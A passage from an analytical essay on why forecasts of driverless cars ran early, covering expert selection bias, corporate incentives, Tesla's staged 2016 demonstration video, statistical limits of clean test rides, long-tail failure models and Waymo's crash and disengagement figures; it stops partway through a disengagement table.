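People who doubt that a technology will work tend not to spend their careers on it. AI Impacts, a group that studies forecasts of human-level AI, applies this idea to them in *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, using a collection of predictions from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The median researcher working on artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with human-level abilities across the board) expected success about two decades sooner than the median AI researcher outside that subfield. People outside AI gave dates several decades later still, though there were very few of them.

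An excess of optimists in a field can distort forecasting only when people rely on that field for most of their forecasts, as they did here. Of the 41 statements in the collection made since 2000, 29 came from AI or AGI researchers, and about 80% of the surveys AI Impacts had recorded were of the same two groups.

The gap between groups could reflect the insiders' greater knowledge rather than bias. AI Impacts acknowledges this but thinks bias is more likely, and treats the size of the gap as a rough upper limit on the bias. Deciding between the two explanations would require comparing the forecasts with outcomes, which weren't available for this comparison.

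Specialists who answer a survey may also differ from those who volunteer a prediction. In 1973 the computer scientist Donald Michie polled people working in or around AI on when machines would reach adult human level. Their answers look later than the dates experts had published unprompted. This is a single poll, and the comparison depends partly on how one groups the dates, but it fits with the cautious answers in the driving surveys.

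The most direct evidence on insiders comes from Delphi surveys, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. In *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, Tichy (2002) used the 1993 German and 1998 Austrian surveys to compare the answers of self-rated top experts with those of participants who rated their own knowledge lower. Optimism rose with self-rated knowledge. Top experts in business were more optimistic than those in universities or public administration, and top experts' optimism was strongest about whether an innovation would be realised and whether the country could lead in exploiting it. Tichy attributes this optimism to the experts' own involvement and their tendency to underestimate how hard it is to put an invention to use and spread it.

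Tichy's finding is a difference between groups, as in the AI Impacts comparison. *Review and Analysis of National Foresight* (2003) gives the Austrian survey a standard horizon of 15 years, so when Tichy wrote, it was too early to measure the error in most of its answers. The same review says the exercise aimed to identify Austrian research strengths, which gave respondents a reason to speak well of their own fields. Brandes compared expert estimates from Britain's foresight programme of the 1990s with later events, which is a stronger test, and also found too much optimism.

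It is unclear how far Tichy's result applies to driverless cars. He found that the bias was stronger for the least pioneering innovations and for organisational ones. A car that drives itself through a city is highly pioneering, which suggests a smaller bias, but running thousands of them as a taxi service is largely an organisational problem.

Tichy's insiders were the optimists, whereas the three engineers who talked to Christiano were more doubtful than he was. Both can be true, because Christiano was an outsider with an unusually high estimate, and he was asking people who dealt with the cars' failures every day. Tichy's business experts were judging whether innovations would succeed commercially. A firm's executives could easily expect self-driving cars sooner than its engineers did. But three conversations are too few to establish this pattern, and Chris Urmson, an engineer, named an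 early date.

People can also drop out of a survey between rounds. In Germany's 1998 Delphi survey, participants with more expertise were more likely to answer the second round in most fields, and were less inclined to agree with the average view. If people with more expertise are also more optimistic, as Tichy found, the final round will lean further towards early dates than the first.

### Reasons to name a date

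Most people with a view on driverless cars had no need to give a year, but founders looking for investors did, because investors want to know when there will be something to sell. Tesla also had customers to persuade. In October 2016 it began selling a "Full Self-Driving" option that the software could not yet deliver, and the option's value depended on how long buyers would have to wait. Lyft and Uber passed most of each fare to a driver, so their investors had good reason to care how soon drivers would be replaced.

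Competitors probably added to the pressure. Ford named 2021 about six weeks after BMW named the same year, and a car maker that refused to give a date might have looked as though it had fallen behind.

A doubtful engineer had much less to gain by speaking up and risked annoying her employer, but some insiders spoke up anyway. In January 2017 Gill Pratt, the head of Toyota's research institute, said at the CES trade show that nobody in the car or computer industries was close to Level 5. He was right. Waymo's taxis are not Level 5, because they run only in limited areas.

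Economists often expect the market to discourage such statements. In *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, Funk (2017) argues that choosing a technology implies a forecast about it, and that investors punish companies for bad choices. *Kahneman on risks from excess confidence and optimism* (2024) quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's nearly opposite view that people and firms pay more for confident, misleading information than for the truth, and that competition among experts can leave a whole industry blind to risk.

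The driving record gives each of them some support. General Motors lost a lot of money on Cruise. But Tesla's shares were worth many times more in 2021 than when Musk named his first deadlines. The rise shows that missing those deadlines did not ruin him, but it doesn't show that investors rewarded his promises, because Tesla was also selling far more cars by then.

Sceptics have incentives too. Brooks's public scorecard gives him a reason to read his criteria in his own favour.

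### Reporting and memory

A journalist who wants a story about driverless cars is more likely to call the person who says "next year" than the one who says "perhaps 2035". This can greatly skew the public record even if every expert is honest and the group as a whole is right. Suppose that in 2015 a hundred engineers predict when driverless cars will arrive, and that their dates follow a bell curve centred on 2030, with about two-thirds between 2024 and 2036. The five earliest dates would average about 2018. A reader who saw only those five would think experts expected driverless cars within three years, and would stop trusting experts on the subject when the cars failed to arrive.

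In 2001 and each year from 2003, the respected magazine *MIT Technology Review* named ten technologies that would "soon have a profound impact on the economy". Its editors picked them after consulting leading specialists, apparently mostly academics. Funk took the forty technologies named from 2001 to 2005 and looked up the market size for each, usually as of 2015. He dropped seven, such as "universal translation", as too vague to measure. Of the remaining 33, four had sales above $10 billion, and at least 21 had sales below $1 billion.

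Funk also lists eight technologies that never appeared on the magazine's lists, though they entered the market after the lists began and passed $10 billion by 2015. Smartphones alone brought in $400 billion. He thinks the editors paid too much attention to new science from universities and too little to how products become good and cheap enough to sell. A tendency to name early dates wouldn't explain why they overlooked smartphones. Apreda, Bonaccorsi and colleagues also found errors in both directions when they checked a foresight exercise on medical devices five years later.

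Funk's test has weaknesses. He picked the missed successes from the business press with hindsight and without a complete list, and sales in 2015 are a crude measure of impact. The cut-off also means that slow successes count as failures. Natural language processing, on the 2001 list, had sales of only $1 billion to $5 billion in 2015, and "universal translation" and "Bayesian machine learning" were not scored. Driverless taxis would also have counted as a failure, because they had no market in 2015.

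The record is also selective because people tend to revisit a prediction when its date arrives. In 2020, plenty of writers looked up what companies had promised for that year, but few had reason to look up predictions for 2040. Until a technology arrives, every forecast of its arrival that has come due was too early, so a tally of those forecasts will show only over-optimism, whatever the spread of the original predictions. Overly cautious forecasts can be identified only later, as Brooks's 2032 date was once Waymo was running in San Francisco.

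### Honest mistakes, advocacy and targets

When a chief executive says self-driving cars will arrive in 2021 and is wrong, she may have believed it, or she may have doubted it but said it because investors or officials would act on it. Or 2021 may have been a target for her staff that reporters took for a forecast. A manager might well choose a date that her team has a 30% chance of meeting, to keep up the pressure. She will miss about seven such dates in ten even if she judged the odds correctly, but outsiders who planned around those dates will still have been misled.

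Companies can also describe a goal differently after missing it. In 2016 Musk publicly set a goal with a deadline about a year away. After customers who had paid for Full Self-Driving sued Tesla, its lawyers argued in 2022 that failing to reach a "long-term, aspirational goal" was not fraud.

The pattern of errors may help to separate mistakes from advocacy, because honest forecasters ought to learn and to err in both directions. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, found that promoters of railways regularly overestimated how many people would use them. In Planetizen's *Most Public Works Forecasts Off By 100%* he says that simple error cannot explain this, since the numbers help to get projects approved. Traffic forecasts for roads were more accurate, but they too had not improved in thirty years. But each new project may have new promoters who are honestly hopeful and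 have not yet learned from earlier errors.

Hope can also shift a sincere estimate. *Desirability bias in foresight* (Ecken, Gnatzy and von der Gracht, 2011) analysed six Delphi studies and found that how much participants wanted a development affected how likely they thought it was. An executive whose fortune depends on driverless cars may therefore believe the optimistic forecasts she makes in public. Musk has repeatedly predicted dates that were too early, an error that helped Tesla each time, and this record fits sincere optimism about as well as it fits advocacy.

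Better evidence would come from situations where speakers lose something if their statements are false, and the simplest of these is a bet. In 2022 the programmers John Carmack and Jeff Atwood bet $10,000 on whether Level 5 cars would be on sale for use in major cities by the start of 2030, with Carmack betting that they would. The money goes to charity, so the loser mainly loses face, but each man committed himself in writing to a stated condition. A bet at even odds shows only whether a person puts the probability above or below 50%. A series of bets at different odds would narrow down that estimate much further, and no head of a car company seems to have offered one.

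Internal documents would be better still, because they can show what a company's engineers were telling its leaders. A public memo by officials at California's Department of Motor Vehicles comes close. In March 2021, when Musk was talking about Level 5 by the end of the year, they asked Tesla's director of Autopilot software about it on a call. Their memo of the call, which became public that May, records his view that Musk's tweet "does not match engineering reality". This is strong evidence of private doubt at a senior level inside Tesla, but it doesn't prove that Musk shared the doubt, as he could have heard it and disagreed.

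A company's spending on self-driving cars reveals little about when it expects them to arrive. Suppose a company can put $1 billion into a project with a one-in-ten chance of earning $50 billion. If success would come at once, the chance is worth $5 billion. If it would take 15 years, and the company discounts future money at 8% a year, the chance is still worth about $1.6 billion. The directors can therefore vote for the project even if they expect it to fail, and to take a long time if it works. This is why Christiano gives little weight to the high valuations of self-driving companies.

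A depot full of vehicles and mechanics loses money every month the software is late, so a company that builds one early probably expects to use it. Uber's Volvo order and Waymo's Jaguar order were weaker commitments than they looked, because both set only a maximum number of cars, which a company can agree to without expecting to buy nearly that many.

Retractions are informative when they come early. Christiano's drop from 60% to below 50% within two years, with five years left, looks like he changed his mind as evidence came in. General Motors gave up its 2019 target in July 2019, when hardly anyone can have still expected the company to meet it. Jim Hackett, then head of Ford, said in April 2019 that the company had "overestimated the arrival of autonomous vehicles", nearly two years before the start of its deadline year, 2021. He kept the 2021 launch but expected its uses to be narrow.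 His statement is decent evidence of what Ford's leadership believed in 2019, but the original promise came from Mark Fields, who had left the company in 2017.

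## What an impressive demonstration does and does not show

Some of the people who predicted early dates had ridden in a prototype that drove well, and a good ride can easily mislead an honest passenger. One ride without an error does not show that the car is reliable on that route, or that it will soon be reliable everywhere. The ride may have gone well by chance, the car may be reliable only on roads its makers know well, or the approach may be right but need another fifteen years of work. The history of driving automation has examples of all three.

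### From Pittsburgh to Victorville

In July 1995, Carnegie Mellon researchers Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem crossed the United States in a second-hand Pontiac minivan called Navlab 5. A program named RALPH used painted lines, road edges and even ruts to find the lane in a camera image, and turned the steering wheel. Jochem (2015) says in *Back to the Future* that the computer steered for 2,797 of the 2,849 miles, or 98.2%. The team had built the vehicle and its software in about four months for less than $20,000.

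RALPH only steered, while the researchers worked the throttle and brake, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Navlab 5*. The software therefore never had to decide whether to slow down. The planned route also kept mostly to interstate highways, which have no traffic lights and very few pedestrians. Even so, the researchers had to take the wheel on newly paved roads without lane markings and when low sun or shadows interfered with the program, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015).

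The percentage is a poor measure of how close the van was to driving itself. Carnegie Mellon University also reports that in 2015 a car from the parts supplier Delphi crossed the country in the other direction and drove itself for 99% of the 3,400 miles. By this measure, twenty years of research had cut the human share only from 1.8% to 1%. That badly understates the progress, because Delphi's car did much more of the work during the miles it drove itself than the van had. The percentages also don't measure how hard the remaining miles were.

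Pomerleau recalls that in 1995 the Carnegie Mellon team expected fully autonomous driving in 10 to 20 years, or between 2005 and 2015. That was at least five years too early even for a taxi service in one suburb, but it was far more cautious than the forecasts of the 2010s, when executives with much better cars named dates two to five years away. The team had just spent a week watching its own system fail, which may have tempered its forecast. Pomerleau was recalling the forecast twenty years later, however, so his memory of it may be inaccurate.

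DARPA's contests were stricter tests because the defence agency chose the course and nobody rode in the vehicles. In March 2004, 15 vehicles set out to cross 142 miles of the Mojave Desert for a $1 million prize (DARPA, 2014). The best travelled about seven and a half miles. Popular Science's *DARPA's Debacle in the Desert* (2004) reports that the race manager had spent months predicting a winner, but just before the start his deputy admitted he couldn't say whether the vehicles would go 1 mile or 20.

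The vehicle that went furthest, Carnegie Mellon's Sandstorm, had a lot of human help before it left. Scientific American described 14 "route editors" in a trailer that morning who checked every metre of the course against satellite images and maps to set the vehicle's speed and direction. Sandstorm then misjudged a hairpin bend by six inches and ran off the edge of the road, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *No team finishes DARPA's Grand Challenge, but look how far they've come*.

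Anyone who judged the field by that morning would have been much too pessimistic. Eighteen months later, in October 2005, five vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course, and Stanford University's entry won in just under seven hours. In November 2007 DARPA moved the contest to a closed air base in Victorville, California, where the vehicles had to obey traffic rules among other moving cars. Six of the eleven finalists completed the course, and the winner averaged about 14 miles an hour. Of the other five, two hit or nearly hit buildings, two froze at junctions and one was in a collision.

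In under four years, the best vehicles went from driving seven miles of empty desert to sixty miles in simulated town traffic at Victorville. Someone who extended that trend could reasonably have expected driverless taxis by the early 2010s, but Waymo did not open its Phoenix service to the public until thirteen years after Victorville. Part of the explanation is that the desert courses had no traffic and the Victorville course had no pedestrians or cyclists.

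### What a clean run implies about the failure rate

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on driving software from 2017 to 2022, rode around Palo Alto in one of Google's cars in about 2014. He told the podcaster Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that the drive was faultless and that he thought at the time the technology was very close. Waymo did not begin offering rides to the public in Palo Alto until 2025.

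Simple statistics show how little one such ride can establish. Suppose a car fails with the same small probability p on every mile, independently of the other miles. The chance that it completes n miles without failing is (1 − p)^n. If a particular value of p would make a clean run rarer than one in twenty, that value is hard to believe after a clean run. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore the p that solves

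(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

Under the statistical rule of three, a 100-mile ride without a failure puts the upper bound on the failure rate at about 3 per 100 miles, so the passenger cannot rule out a car that fails every 33 miles on average.

In the cities where Waymo's driverless cars operate, human drivers have an estimated 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or one every 265,000 miles, according to figures Waymo publishes. A car that had injury crashes a thousand times as often as human drivers do, or one every 265 miles, would still complete a 100-mile ride without one about 69% of the time.

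A passenger also notices late braking, hesitation and near misses, which are much more common than injuries, so an attentive engineer learns more from a smooth ride than the rule of three suggests. But Karpathy, who was an attentive engineer, still overestimated how close the technology was.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation used the same formula to calculate how much test driving a company would need to show that its cars were safe enough. Americans suffered about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its cars had a death rate no higher than this, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a single death. A hundred test cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, rather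 than just setting an upper limit on it, would take about 8.8 billion miles.

The table shows rule-of-three results for milder outcomes as well, alongside Waymo's record up to June 2026, when its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel.

| Outcome | Human rate | Clean miles needed to match it | Waymo's count in 271.3 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any reported injury | 3.77 per million miles | 0.8 million | About 180 |
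| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 per million miles | 14 million | About 3 |
| Death | 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million | Not given separately |

Waymo's cars have had injury crashes, so the rule of three, which requires a clean record, no longer applies to them, and it is more useful to compare their crash rate with that of human drivers. Waymo estimates that human drivers covering the same distance would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death, while its cars had about three. Luck might partly explain such a small count, but it can't plausibly account for the gap, because the 95% upper limit on a count of three is only about nine. For injury crashes of any kind, the reduction is 82%.

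The evidence on deaths is much weaker. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles. Even a perfect record over that distance would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's standard, which requires 275 million miles without a death. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. If crashes count regardless of fault, that death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles.

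These are also a company's own calculations. The human figures come from police records, which miss many minor crashes, so Waymo's analysts have to correct for that and for differences between streets. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covering about 50 million miles, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The size of the advantage depends on which crashes are counted, but it now seems well established that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers on city streets.

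Raw crash totals can make a self-driving system look worse than it is. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) notes that Waymo's vehicles were in 536 of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes reported in California by 19 November 2026. Waymo's share is probably high mostly because it drives most of the autonomous miles.

No ride in 2014 could have provided this kind of evidence. It took a working taxi service to produce it, so earlier forecasters had to rely on weaker evidence.

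### How far a clean ride should move a forecast

The rule of three puts a limit on the failure rate, but a forecaster wants to know whether a product is near. For that she can use Bayes' rule, which updates a belief according to how much more likely the evidence would be if the belief were true. The numbers in this example are invented. Before the ride, she gives a 20% chance that the company is "near", meaning that it will open a public driverless service within three years. If it is near, a ride on a route the company has chosen goes well 95% of the time. If it is far away, the ride still goes well 70% of the time, because the company has picked a route its car can manage. After a clean ride, her belief that it is near should be

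(0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.70) = 0.19 / 0.75 ≈ 25%.

The ride was nearly flawless, but it moved her forecast by only five percentage points. The update is limited by the 70% chance that a company with years of work left could have given her the same ride, and the 95% matters less than people expect. Navlab 5 suggests that the first chance can be high, since it steered itself for 98% of a trip across a continent 25 years before the first public driverless taxi service.

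Other evidence would move her further, again with invented numbers and starting each time from 20%.

| What she sees | Chance if near | Chance if far | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clean ride on a route the company chose | 95% | 70% | 25% |
| A failure on that ride | 5% | 30% | 4% |
| Clean rides on ten such routes, each an independent test | 60% | 2.8% | 84% |
| One clean ride on a hard route that she chose that morning | 80% | 10% | 67% |
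| A film of the best of 30 attempts on the company's route | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 20% |

In this example, a failure is more informative than a success, because a company that is nearly ready should seldom fail on its own route. Not every failure is so informative. The teams in the 2004 desert race failed at the first attempt, but they had built their vehicles in about a year, and even teams close to success could easily have failed.

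The ten rides change her belief a lot only because they are independent tests. Ten runs along one rehearsed street in the same weather would mostly succeed or fail together, so she should count them as little more than one test.

The film in the last row is no evidence of how reliable the car is, because the makers can keep trying until a run works. A car that completed a route only one time in ten would still have a 96% chance of at least one clean run in 30 attempts. A viewer who sees only the finished film cannot tell how many attempts failed.

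Tesla released a video of this kind in October 2016, the month it began selling its "Full Self-Driving" option. It shows a Model X driving on town streets and a highway, stopping at a red light and moving off at a green one. According to the opening caption, the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons", and Musk tweeted that the car drove with "no human input at all", as Reuters' *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies* (2023) reports.

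Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, described how the company made its 2016 video promoting self-driving when he testified in 2022 in a lawsuit over a fatal crash. The car followed a predetermined route with the help of a three-dimensional map and used technology that Tesla had not released to customers, according to *Tesla engineer testifies that 2016 video promoting self-driving was faked*. He said that drivers had taken over during test runs and that one car hit a fence in Tesla's car park while the team was trying to show it parking itself.

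Newser's *Engineer Says Tesla Self-Driving Video Was Staged* (2023) quotes the engineer as saying that the film was meant to show what was possible, not "to accurately portray what was available for customers in 2016". Companies often present prototypes this way, and a filmed prototype can be honest if viewers know what they are watching. The caption said only that the car was driving itself. It left out the map, the rehearsed route and the failed attempts, which viewers needed to know about to judge how close the product was.

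### From one road to every road

Even if good evidence shows that a car is reliable on the roads where it has driven, anyone who concludes that it will soon drive everywhere is making a large assumption about how much work remains.

The first-step fallacy is the mistake of treating an early success as the first stretch of a continuous path to the final goal. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, traces the term to the philosopher and linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI research, used it for the belief that any improvement in a program, however trivial, counts as progress towards human-level intelligence. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this belief to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree had made progress towards landing on the moon.

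The monkey comparison is too harsh for driving. Many of those who built vehicles for DARPA's contests went on to work on Google's cars, where much of what they had learned was useful. One was Chris Urmson, who had been technical director of the winning team at Victorville. But progress was not continuous. The 1995 van had no detailed maps or laser sensors, and Pomerleau had abandoned his previous steering program months before the trip because he could not improve it enough. A researcher who expected RALPH itself to grow into a driverless car would have been wrong, even though research on driverless cars eventually succeeded.

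The charge of fallacy can also mislead. Bar-Hillel, who worked on machine translation, argued in 1960 that fully automatic, high-quality translation was unattainable. Translation programs are now good enough that Mitchell lists translation between hundreds of languages among the things that have proved relatively easy for machines. An early success does not guarantee the rest, but forecasters cannot use that fact to estimate how long the rest will take.

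The Australian economist John Quiggin describes making the mistake himself in *Getting it wrong on self-driving vehicles* (John Q, 2021). He had long contrasted rapid progress in computing with stagnation in transport. When vehicles succeeded in desert trials, he took this as a sign that computing had finally reached transport, "when in fact only the easiest part of the problem was solved". He gave the trials more weight than they deserved because they fitted a larger story about technology.

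He adds two other causes. He was getting older and had never liked driving, so he wanted the cars to arrive. He also tends to defend a position once he has taken it, and he defended this one against many commenters who told him he was wrong. Because this is his own account, written after he had decided he was mistaken, it's hard to tell which cause mattered most. He was writing in December 2021, when Waymo's Phoenix service had been open to the public for over a year. He had been enthusiastic too early, but the cars turned out to be closer than he made them sound in his retraction.

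Rodney Brooks offers a different explanation of why people generalise so readily from a good performance. He thinks they apply to machines a rule of thumb that works well for other people. *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017) distinguishes performance, how well a system does a particular task, from competence, the wider set of abilities that a person doing that task would have. If someone says that a photograph shows people playing frisbee in a park, we assume she also knows roughly how far frisbees can fly and that people don't eat them. A program that produced the same caption in 2017 lacked that knowledge.

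Driving tests depend on this rule of thumb. An examiner watches a learner for well under an hour, then licenses her to drive in snow, through roadworks and past accidents that the test never included. This very small sample works tolerably well because the examiner already knows a great deal about the learner, who can recognise a child, understands why a road has been closed and wants to stay alive. The test checks a few skills that people lack until they learn to drive, and the examiner takes the rest for granted.

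A passenger can infer less from a prototype's good drive than from a human driver's. A person who can hold a lane from Pittsburgh to San Diego can also see a stopped lorry ahead and brake for it, but RALPH produced only a steering direction.

Waymo's troubles on freeways in 2026 show the same gap in a far better system. Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, so its excellent record on city streets was not direct evidence of how safely its cars would drive on freeways. A human who had driven hundreds of millions of miles in town with so few serious crashes would surely know to keep out of a closed freeway lane. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) describes a recall filing that lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. California's regulator called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard" to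 the public.

The filing shows that the cars' skill in town had not carried over to those roads as a person's would. It does not establish that the cars were more dangerous there than human drivers, because none of the eleven incidents caused a collision or an injury, and people drive into roadworks too.

### When a demonstration is good evidence

Demonstrations can still be very informative, and a forecaster who ignores them all will be late to notice when a technology starts to work. They are most useful for judging whether something can be done at all. After March 2004, a person could reasonably doubt that any existing vehicle could cross a desert on its own. The 2005 race removed that doubt despite the small sample, because one finisher is enough to prove that finishing is possible.

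A demonstration is also good evidence that a product can work if it does the same thing in the same conditions with the same human help. The 1995 drive was good evidence that a computer could keep a car in its lane on a motorway while a person supervised. Pomerleau and Jochem founded a company that sold a version of RALPH to warn commercial drivers who were drifting out of their lane, and motorway steering assistance later became common. The error was to apply the result to a car with nobody responsible for it.

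Karpathy now says that demonstrations leave him "extremely unimpressed" because of what he calls the demo-to-product gap. He says the gap is widest where failures have serious consequences. Companies close it through a "march of nines", in which each tenfold cut in failures takes about as much work as the one before. He gives the least credit to a demonstration prepared just to show a visitor, and a little more to one the visitor can interact with.

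That ranking fits the Bayesian example, in which a demonstration is strong evidence if a company far from having a product would struggle to stage it. Engineers cannot easily rehearse a route they have never seen. If an outsider chooses the route, the hour and the weather, the company cannot pick conditions that avoid its car's weaknesses. Many runs under varied conditions limit the role of luck, as long as the company reports every attempt, including those in which a person intervened.

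DARPA's contests had several of these features. The agency picked the courses, rivals ran on the same day, and everybody could count the failures. At Victorville, the teams received the road map only 24 hours ahead. The contests were still weak evidence about driverless city taxis, mainly because the conditions were far easier than a city's.

Waymo's public opening near Phoenix in October 2020 was much better evidence about taxis. Customers decided where and when to travel within the service area, no employee sat in the car, and some riders posted long videos of their trips without asking the company. One from May 2021 shows a car that mishandled traffic cones, blocked a road and drove off as a support worker arrived. Riders could publish good trips as well as bad ones that a company would hardly have chosen to show, so a forecaster in 2021 could learn more from their videos than from anything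 Tesla or Google had staged.

She could learn that driverless taxis worked, with occasional embarrassing failures, in sunny suburbs with wide streets. She would still have known little about how they would handle San Francisco's hills and crowds, and almost nothing about how they would handle snow.

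## Rare situations and the slow growth of reliability

Engineers remove a self-driving car's common failures first. Progress then slows, because the remaining failures come from a huge number of situations, each so rare that a test car may drive for years without encountering it. In the mid-2010s the cars were still improving very fast, and forecasters who distrusted demonstrations could look at that trend instead. Anyone who assumed it would continue could reasonably expect driverless taxis in many cities by about 2020.

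### The long tail

The long tail is the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common enough to matter. One of them led Waymo to recall its software in November 2026. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes a collision that occurred after a car followed an officer's directions at a junction and something then briefly hid the officer. Officers directing traffic and blocked views are both fairly common, but a car can drive a very long way before it meets both at the wrong moment.

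A large fleet often encounters rare situations. An American who drives 13,000 miles a year for sixty years covers about 780,000 miles. Waymo's cars drive over four million miles a week and cover that distance in less than a day and a half, so they face once-in-a-lifetime situations several times a week.

A simple model with invented numbers shows what this does to progress. Suppose that a new car fails in every kind of awkward situation until engineers fix that kind. The commonest kind arises once every 100 miles, and the kth commonest arises 1/k² as often, so the second arises every 400 miles and the tenth every 10,000. This is a power law, because frequency falls as a fixed power of rank. After engineers fix the n commonest kinds, the failures per mile that remain are

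(1/100) × [1/(n+1)² + 1/(n+2)² + …] ≈ 1/(100n)

| Kinds fixed | Share of failures left | Miles between failures | How often the next kind arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 61 | Every 100 miles |
| 10 | 5.8% | 1,050 | Every 12,100 miles |
| 100 | 0.6% | 10,000 | Every million miles |
| 1,000 | 0.06% | 100,000 | Every 100 million miles |
| 10,000 | 0.006% | 1 million | Every 10 billion miles |

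The first ten fixes cut the failure rate seventeenfold, but the next ten only halve it. After that, each tenfold cut in the failure rate takes ten times as many fixes as the one before. Engineers also have to find the problems, and a test fleet that drives a million miles a year would meet the 101st most common kind about once a year and the 1,001st about once a century.

The result depends heavily on how steeply the frequencies fall. If the exponent were 1.5 instead of 2, each additional nine of reliability would take about a hundred times as many fixes as the last, and if it were 3, only about three times as many. Nobody outside the companies knew the real exponent in 2016, and the companies may not have known it either.

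### Estimating what nobody has seen

There is a way to estimate how much of the tail remains unseen. Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good worked it out while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953. An engineer sorts a log of N awkward situations into kinds and counts those that occurred exactly once, N₁. The Good–Turing estimate is

chance that the next situation is of a new kind ≈ N₁ / N

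This is because N₁ of the N entries in the log are the only ones of their kind. If we pick an entry at random, the chance that someone who had read all the others would not have seen its kind before is therefore N₁/N.

In the model above, a car that had driven a million miles would have met about 16,400 awkward situations of some 177 kinds, and about 89 of those kinds only once. The estimated chance that the next awkward situation is of a new kind is therefore 89/16,400, or roughly 0.5%. At that rate, the car would meet a new kind about every 11,000 miles, which is roughly what an ordinary driver covers in a year.

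The estimate of how often new situations will come up assumes that future driving will resemble the driving in the log, so it fails when a company moves into a new city or the first snow falls. It also depends on an engineer's judgement about which events count as the same, because narrow enough categories make every event unique. It doesn't measure how dangerous the new situations will be, which a forecaster also needs to know. A company could calculate the estimate from its own logs, but outsiders didn't have those logs in the 2010s and still don't.

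### The cost of each nine

Karpathy's "march of nines", in which each nine takes the same amount of work, is more hopeful than the model. In his interview with Patel, he guesses that his team at Tesla gained two or three nines in about five years, and says that more remain. On this view, engineers make steady progress, but their customers notice less and less of it. Going from 99% to 99.9% takes as much work as going from 90% to 99%, but it removes nine failures per thousand attempts instead of ninety.

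A count of nines also needs a unit, such as a trip or a mile. A car that completes 99.9% of ten-mile trips without a failure fails about every 10,000 miles, while one that completes 99.9% of single miles fails about every 1,000, so two engineers who both claim three nines may be describing failure rates that differ by a factor of ten.

Perrone works with a harsher rule, in which each nine costs far more than the last. He adapts a formula that engineers first developed for military equipment:

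failure rate = α × t^(−β) × s

Here t is the total distance driven, α reflects how bad the system was at the start, β is how quickly it improves with experience, and s is the average number of deaths in a fatal failure. With α = 0.01, s = 2 and a target of one death per 100 million miles, the distance required is (2 × 10⁶)^(1/β). If β is 0.5, that is four trillion miles, somewhat more than all Americans drive in a year. If β is 0.3, it is about 10²¹ miles, which is impossible to drive.

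The long-tail model leads to the same kind of curve. If engineers fixed each kind of situation perfectly the first time it arose, the failure rate would fall in inverse proportion to the square root of the distance driven, which is Perrone's formula with β = 0.5. Each additional nine of reliability, a tenfold cut in the failure rate, would then take a hundred times the mileage.

Waymo has done much better than these numbers imply, so Perrone's example is clearly too pessimistic for city taxis. With β at 0.5, his example gives about one death every 820,000 miles for a company that has driven 271 million. Over that distance, Waymo's driverless cars had been in about three crashes with a serious injury or death. The comparison is a little unfair because the 271 million miles leave out simulation and test drives with a person at the wheel, which Waymo also learns from. Perrone also notes that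 β can rise as a team gets better at learning.

His kind of formula can also be consistent with Karpathy's. If a company's total mileage doubles every six months, it grows a hundredfold about every 3.3 years, and at β = 0.5 each hundredfold increase adds a nine. If the growth slows, for example because investors lose patience, each new nine takes longer.

### Sixteen doublings

Even when progress is steady, it is hard to predict when a car will be reliable enough. Suppose that in January 2016 a car has one serious failure every 1,000 miles and needs to reach one every 100 million, roughly the rate of road deaths in the United States. The distance between failures must grow by a factor of 100,000, which takes log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 doublings.

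| Distance between failures doubles every | Time needed | Finishing date |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 8.3 years | Spring 2024 |
| 9 months | 12.5 years | Mid-2028 |
| 12 months | 16.6 years | August 2032 |
| 18 months | 24.9 years | Late 2040 |

Karpathy's estimate of two or three nines in five years means that reliability doubled every six to nine months. That range shifts the projected finish by four years, even though he was describing a period he had lived through. A forecaster who assumes that reliability doubles every six months, when it actually takes twelve, will predict the finish more than eight years too soon. She would struggle to notice the mistake early, because after one year she would expect a fourfold improvement and see a twofold one, and a change of test routes could easily account for the difference.

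The choice of target matters as much. A car that starts at one failure per 1,000 miles needs only eight doublings to match the human rate of injury crashes, about one every 265,000 miles. If each doubling takes six months, that takes four years instead of eight. Companies also did not have to match the human death rate before opening a service. Waymo started its public service near Phoenix in 2020 with far too few miles to estimate its death rate, so the launch date depended partly on how much evidence its managers and regulators wanted.

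### What the disengagement reports suggested

The main public data on progress came from California, which required companies testing with a driver to report their mileage and disengagements every year. These are rounded figures from the reports of Google's car project, which became Waymo at the end of 2016.

| Year | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,200 |
| 2016 | 5,100 |
| 2017 | 5,600 |
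| 2018 | 11,000 |
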